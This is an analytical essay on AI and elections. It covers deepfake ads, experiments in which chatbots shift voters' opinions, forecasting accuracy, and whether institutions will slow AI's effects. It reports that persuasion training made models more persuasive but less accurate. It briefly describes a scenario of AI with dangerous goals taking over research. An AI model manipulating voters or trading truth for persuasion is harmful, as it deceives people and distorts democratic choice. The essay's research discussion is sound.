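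Anyone who concluded from 2024 that AI would stay marginal in campaigns was wrong about its use by 2026. Ten days before polling day, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect of AI-made advertisements was yet to be seen, and nobody has published a measurement of it since.

The indirect evidence is mixed. A Utah Valley University study, covered in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, found that deepfakes moved opinion about as much as real recordings and seemed at least as credible. But real political advertising moves opinion very little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable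 voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout.

Ordinary campaign advertisements have little effect, so a fake that works only as well as one would mainly save campaigns money. The exception would be a fake that shows an opponent saying something disastrous that they never said.

AI advertisements can also hurt the candidate who pays for them. FiftyPlusOne, a polling and analysis site, describes growing evidence of such a backlash. Andrew Cuomo drew wide criticism for AI-made attacks on Zohran Mamdani in New York's 2025 mayoral race, which Mamdani won. That race alone doesn't prove the ads backfired, since Cuomo had other problems.

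In October 2026, 43 per cent of voters told pollsters that AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Asking voters is a strange way to measure this, because people who are still fooled will answer no.

### Chatbots that change minds

The newer worry is that conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions. In December 2025 *Nature* and *Science* each published large experiments that found they can.

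Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Each conversation had three to five rounds. In the United States, conversations took about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. Typical video advertisements have smaller effects. Roughly a third of the chatbot's effect remained more than a month later, according to reading notes on the paper.

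*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 people discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Bigger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points, according to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

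Giving a finished model extra training in persuasion mattered more, raising its effect by up to 51 per cent, as did better instructions, which raised it by up to 27 per cent. These are relative gains, so the extra training could raise a ten-point effect to about 15 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less, although many of the warnings before 2024 had stressed it. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

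*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts, so Klint's claim about what AI "can" do was sound as a forecast of ability.

The *Nature* experiments don't show that chatbots will swing elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a press release carried by Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. The researchers also paid participants and measured their opinions straight afterwards. During a campaign, voters can ignore a chatbot, and opposing campaigns will have chatbots too.

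A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. The share of voters who change sides by polling day is about

*r* × *e* × *k*,

where *r* is the share of voters who have such a conversation, *e* is the immediate shift and *k* is the part of it that lasts. Take *e* as four points and *k* as one third, and assume generously that one point on the scale means one vote in a hundred. If 5 per cent of voters had the conversation, about 0.07 per cent would switch. Trump's lead in the three states that decided the 2016 election was about 0.6 per cent of the votes there, so reversing it would have taken 0.3 per cent switching. For that, about 22 per cent of voters would have had to talk to the persuasive chatbot while nobody talked to a rival one.

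Twenty-two per cent is far more people than a campaign can usually get into a six-minute argument, but a company whose chatbot people already use every day could conceivably reach that many. Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. The experiments provide good evidence about *e* and fair evidence about *k*, but no evidence about *r*, which is the number most likely to change.

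### Forecasting abilities and forecasting consequences

The warnings about 2024 overestimated a consequence of AI, but forecasts of AI systems' abilities have mostly underestimated them.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its review in 2025 covered the questions that had come due. On AI, it compared the results that systems had actually reached with the probability each group had given to those results:

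| Result that AI reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 | 8.6 |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, both close to 1, the worst possible score. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will change slowly, which makes them more accurate on most questions but made them less accurate here. The specialists did better on AI but were still much too cautious. Across all the questions that had come due, including those on subjects such as climate and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate.

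In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that covered both AI technology and its effects on society. It described widely used chatbots and AI assistants more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and its account of the technology has held up impressively. In the scenario, the internet also divides into territories under rival regimes of censorship and AI-powered propaganda. Americans on the left and right have since drifted towards different platforms, but Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter explains much of that, and no contribution from AI propaganda has been measured.

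The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the difference by separating the invention of a method from its use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that use lags invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Campaign advertising is not one of those fields, and the lag there was one election cycle. Even then, use may have no effect, since a campaign can buy 220 AI advertisements without changing a vote.

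### Calvo's forecast, bias by bias

The habits behind the errors about social media might also affect forecasts about AI, such as one from early 2026. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that, "in the long term", videos and images made with AI will "desensitize" voters, who will care less whether information is accurate. This was one sentence to a reporter, so it would be unfair to treat it as Calvo's considered theory. But many people now fear the same outcome, and many of the social media forecasts were no more formal.

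Desirability bias is unlikely because nobody wants this outcome. But experts were already gloomy about technology and democracy before generative AI arrived, so a gloomy prediction now sounds right on less evidence than it would have in 2010.

The discussion in 2026 also relied on a few striking cases, especially a deepfake from the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. A better comparison is the edited clips and out-of-context pictures listed by the Texas Tribune, which were part of elections long before AI. If those made voters care less about accuracy, the effect should already be visible in older data, and AI would be adding to an existing trend. Otherwise, Calvo would need to explain why realistic fakes should be different.

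The forecast also assumes that voters will keep encountering AI mainly through videos that other people have made. But users now ask AI to weigh in on public political arguments on social media, and many ask a chatbot whether something is true. The answers might repair some of the damage or make it worse, and the forecast does not account for either possibility.

The first campaigns to use AI tools are not typical either. Nine in ten of the AI advertisements in the midterms came from groups on one side, so the ads' style and honesty may reflect those groups more than AI's general effect on campaigning.

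Both the makers of fakes and voters will adapt. In 2024 an extra finger often gave a fake image away, but the makers have since fixed that. Voters can respond by trusting less of what they see. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry people who have learned to suspect fakes may start to doubt real footage. A politician caught on camera could then dismiss the recording as AI-generated. Calvo's forecast doesn't account for the possibility that voters might doubt everything because they still care about accuracy.

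The same delays apply to AI. AI advertisements spread within one election cycle, but any change in what voters care about would take much longer to show. Research will be slower still. The *Nature* paper appeared 13 months after the American election it studied, which is fast for political science. By the time solid studies of the 2026 advertisements appear, campaigns may well be using something else.

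Finally, Calvo's forecast cannot be proved wrong as written, because "in the long term" sets no deadline and the sentence includes no measure of desensitisation.

### The forecast rewritten

Testing a forecast that voters will become desensitised to dishonesty requires measuring how much they mind it. In a survey experiment, researchers can describe an invented candidate from each voter's own party and tell a random half of the voters that the candidate's advertisement showed an opponent saying words the opponent never said. The gap in support between the two halves is the penalty for faking, which should shrink if voters become desensitised.

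The rewritten forecast could read as follows.

> These forecasts were made in December 2026 and concern registered voters in the United States. (1) In October 2032 the penalty for faking will be less than half its spring 2027 level (25 per cent probability). (2) In addition, the penalty will have shrunk by at least 3 points more in the television markets where campaigns spent most per voter on AI-made advertisements than in those where they spent least (10 per cent probability).

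The probabilities are only examples, and another forecaster could defend quite different ones. Part 1 is an outcome forecast, and Part 2 adds the comparison required for an effect forecast.

Suppose the penalty is 12 points everywhere in 2027, and by 2032 it is 4 points in the markets with the most AI advertising and 7 in those with the least. The average is then 5.5, so part 1 is true. The penalty fell by 8 points in the first group and 5 in the second, and the difference of 3 is just enough to make part 2 true. If the penalty had instead fallen to 5.5 in both groups, part 1 would be true and part 2 false, and something other than AI advertising, such as the conduct of politicians, would be the more likely cause. In that case, the forecaster would score 0.56 on part 1 and 0.01 on part 2.

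Checking part 2 requires a very large sample. The comparison involves eight groups of people (two years, two kinds of market, and told or not told). With about 8,500 people in each group, or 68,000 in all, a difference of 3 points is barely distinguishable from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more people than that, so a sample this large is possible, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 voters would be far too small.

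Campaigns also spend most where races are close, and voters there see more dishonest advertising of every kind. Researchers can avoid this problem by using television markets that cross state lines, where some viewers see advertisements for races they cannot vote in. A harder problem is that campaigns leave most AI advertisements unlabelled, so any figure for spending on them will be too low. Many also run online, where television market boundaries have little effect on who sees them.

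A newspaper sentence will never include all this, and it shouldn't. But someone has to run the survey in 2027, because nobody can collect the baseline later.

### Three ways in which AI is different

There are good objections to inferring from the record on social media that AI's effects will also turn out smaller and slower than people fear.

AI is changing faster than social media did. The earliest AI systems tested for persuasion were on average no better than human communicators and could not match professional debaters, but by June 2026 AI was beating world champions. Evidence about a system from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to one from 2027, which weakens the reassurance that people took from 2024. Faster change does little to support the alarmed forecasts either, because it makes AI's effects harder to predict in both directions, and because the quality of the argument was never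 the main obstacle to swinging an election.

AI systems can also write messages, answer replies and carry out tasks on their own, whereas Facebook and Twitter carried what people wrote. This objection is the most serious of the three, because the forecasts about social media failed in large part because of how other people behaved, such as soldiers who stopped protecting their rulers and companies that did the censors' work. If AI systems took over policing or surveillance, a ruler would need the consent of fewer people, and past cases in which soldiers refused orders would be a poor guide. No government has such a force today, so the argument is still speculative.

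Forecasts of AI are also better documented than forecasts of social media were. The Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities on questions with set dates and published a review that embarrassed its best forecasters. It now regularly questions a standing panel of specialists and superforecasters. Apart from the Pew and Elon surveys, nothing like this existed for social media. So far, the AI questions that have come due are mostly about test scores and other measures of ability. Few concern AI's effects on trust, elections or the distribution of power, the areas where forecasters of social media went wrong.

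### Will institutions set the pace?

Disagreement about AI's effects on society is now largely about whether existing institutions will slow them down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. They announced a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks.

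They place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to remove the bottlenecks. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century's progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other camp treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants to make the technology fit them.

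Kokotajlo expects abrupt change. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, AI systems take over AI research and become vastly superior to people within about a year. According to Prospect, he thinks such systems could make people almost unbelievably prosperous and healthy, but that their goals would be unknowable and dangerous. If AI improves itself that quickly, how slowly hospitals and parliaments change may not matter for long.

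Kapoor and colleagues think this depends on whether AI can automate AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI could not automate such research at the time. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and they should, because other evidence about AI has gone out of date quickly.

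Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how the views differ. Someone who expects abrupt change may say that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, so discovering drugs was never the slow part. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for instance by replacing parts of them with computer simulation.

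Drug approvals could be used to score forecasts of AI's effects. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. If approvals tripled by 2032 in countries that had not changed their trial rules, those who expect abrupt change would have been right. If approvals rose only where governments had reformed trials, Kapoor and colleagues would have been right. Their claim that institutions matter "more" than capabilities, as they word it, has no date or measure, so almost any outcome could fit it.

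The record on social media mostly supports the view that institutions shape a technology's effects. Social networks spread within a few years, but their political effects depended on armies, parties and courts. But institutions can also stop resisting a technology quickly. American campaigns avoided AI advertisements in one election and spent $187 million on them in the next.

### Repeating the mistakes made with social media

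Schneier and Sanders begin their MIT Technology Review essay, *Let’s not make the same mistakes with AI*, with the change in opinion of social media, from praise for its part in the Arab uprisings to blame for misinformation and polarisation. They argue that five features of the social media business caused the harm, and that AI shares them: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopoly.

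The evidence for some of the harms they start from is weaker than the essay's opening suggests. The essay cites a survey in which Americans blamed social media for partisan polarisation, but public opinion is weak evidence of what a technology did. Most experiments have found that social media has little effect on hostility between parties, and most Americans see very little false news.

Their case for rules does not depend on those harms, however. A company that earns its money from advertising has a reason to collect personal data and keep people talking, whether or not it changes any votes. The comparison has already proved useful on this point, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. And if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users ever favoured a candidate, *r* would be large from the first day, and there would be no rival chatbot of the same size to cancel it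 out unless governments had kept the market open.
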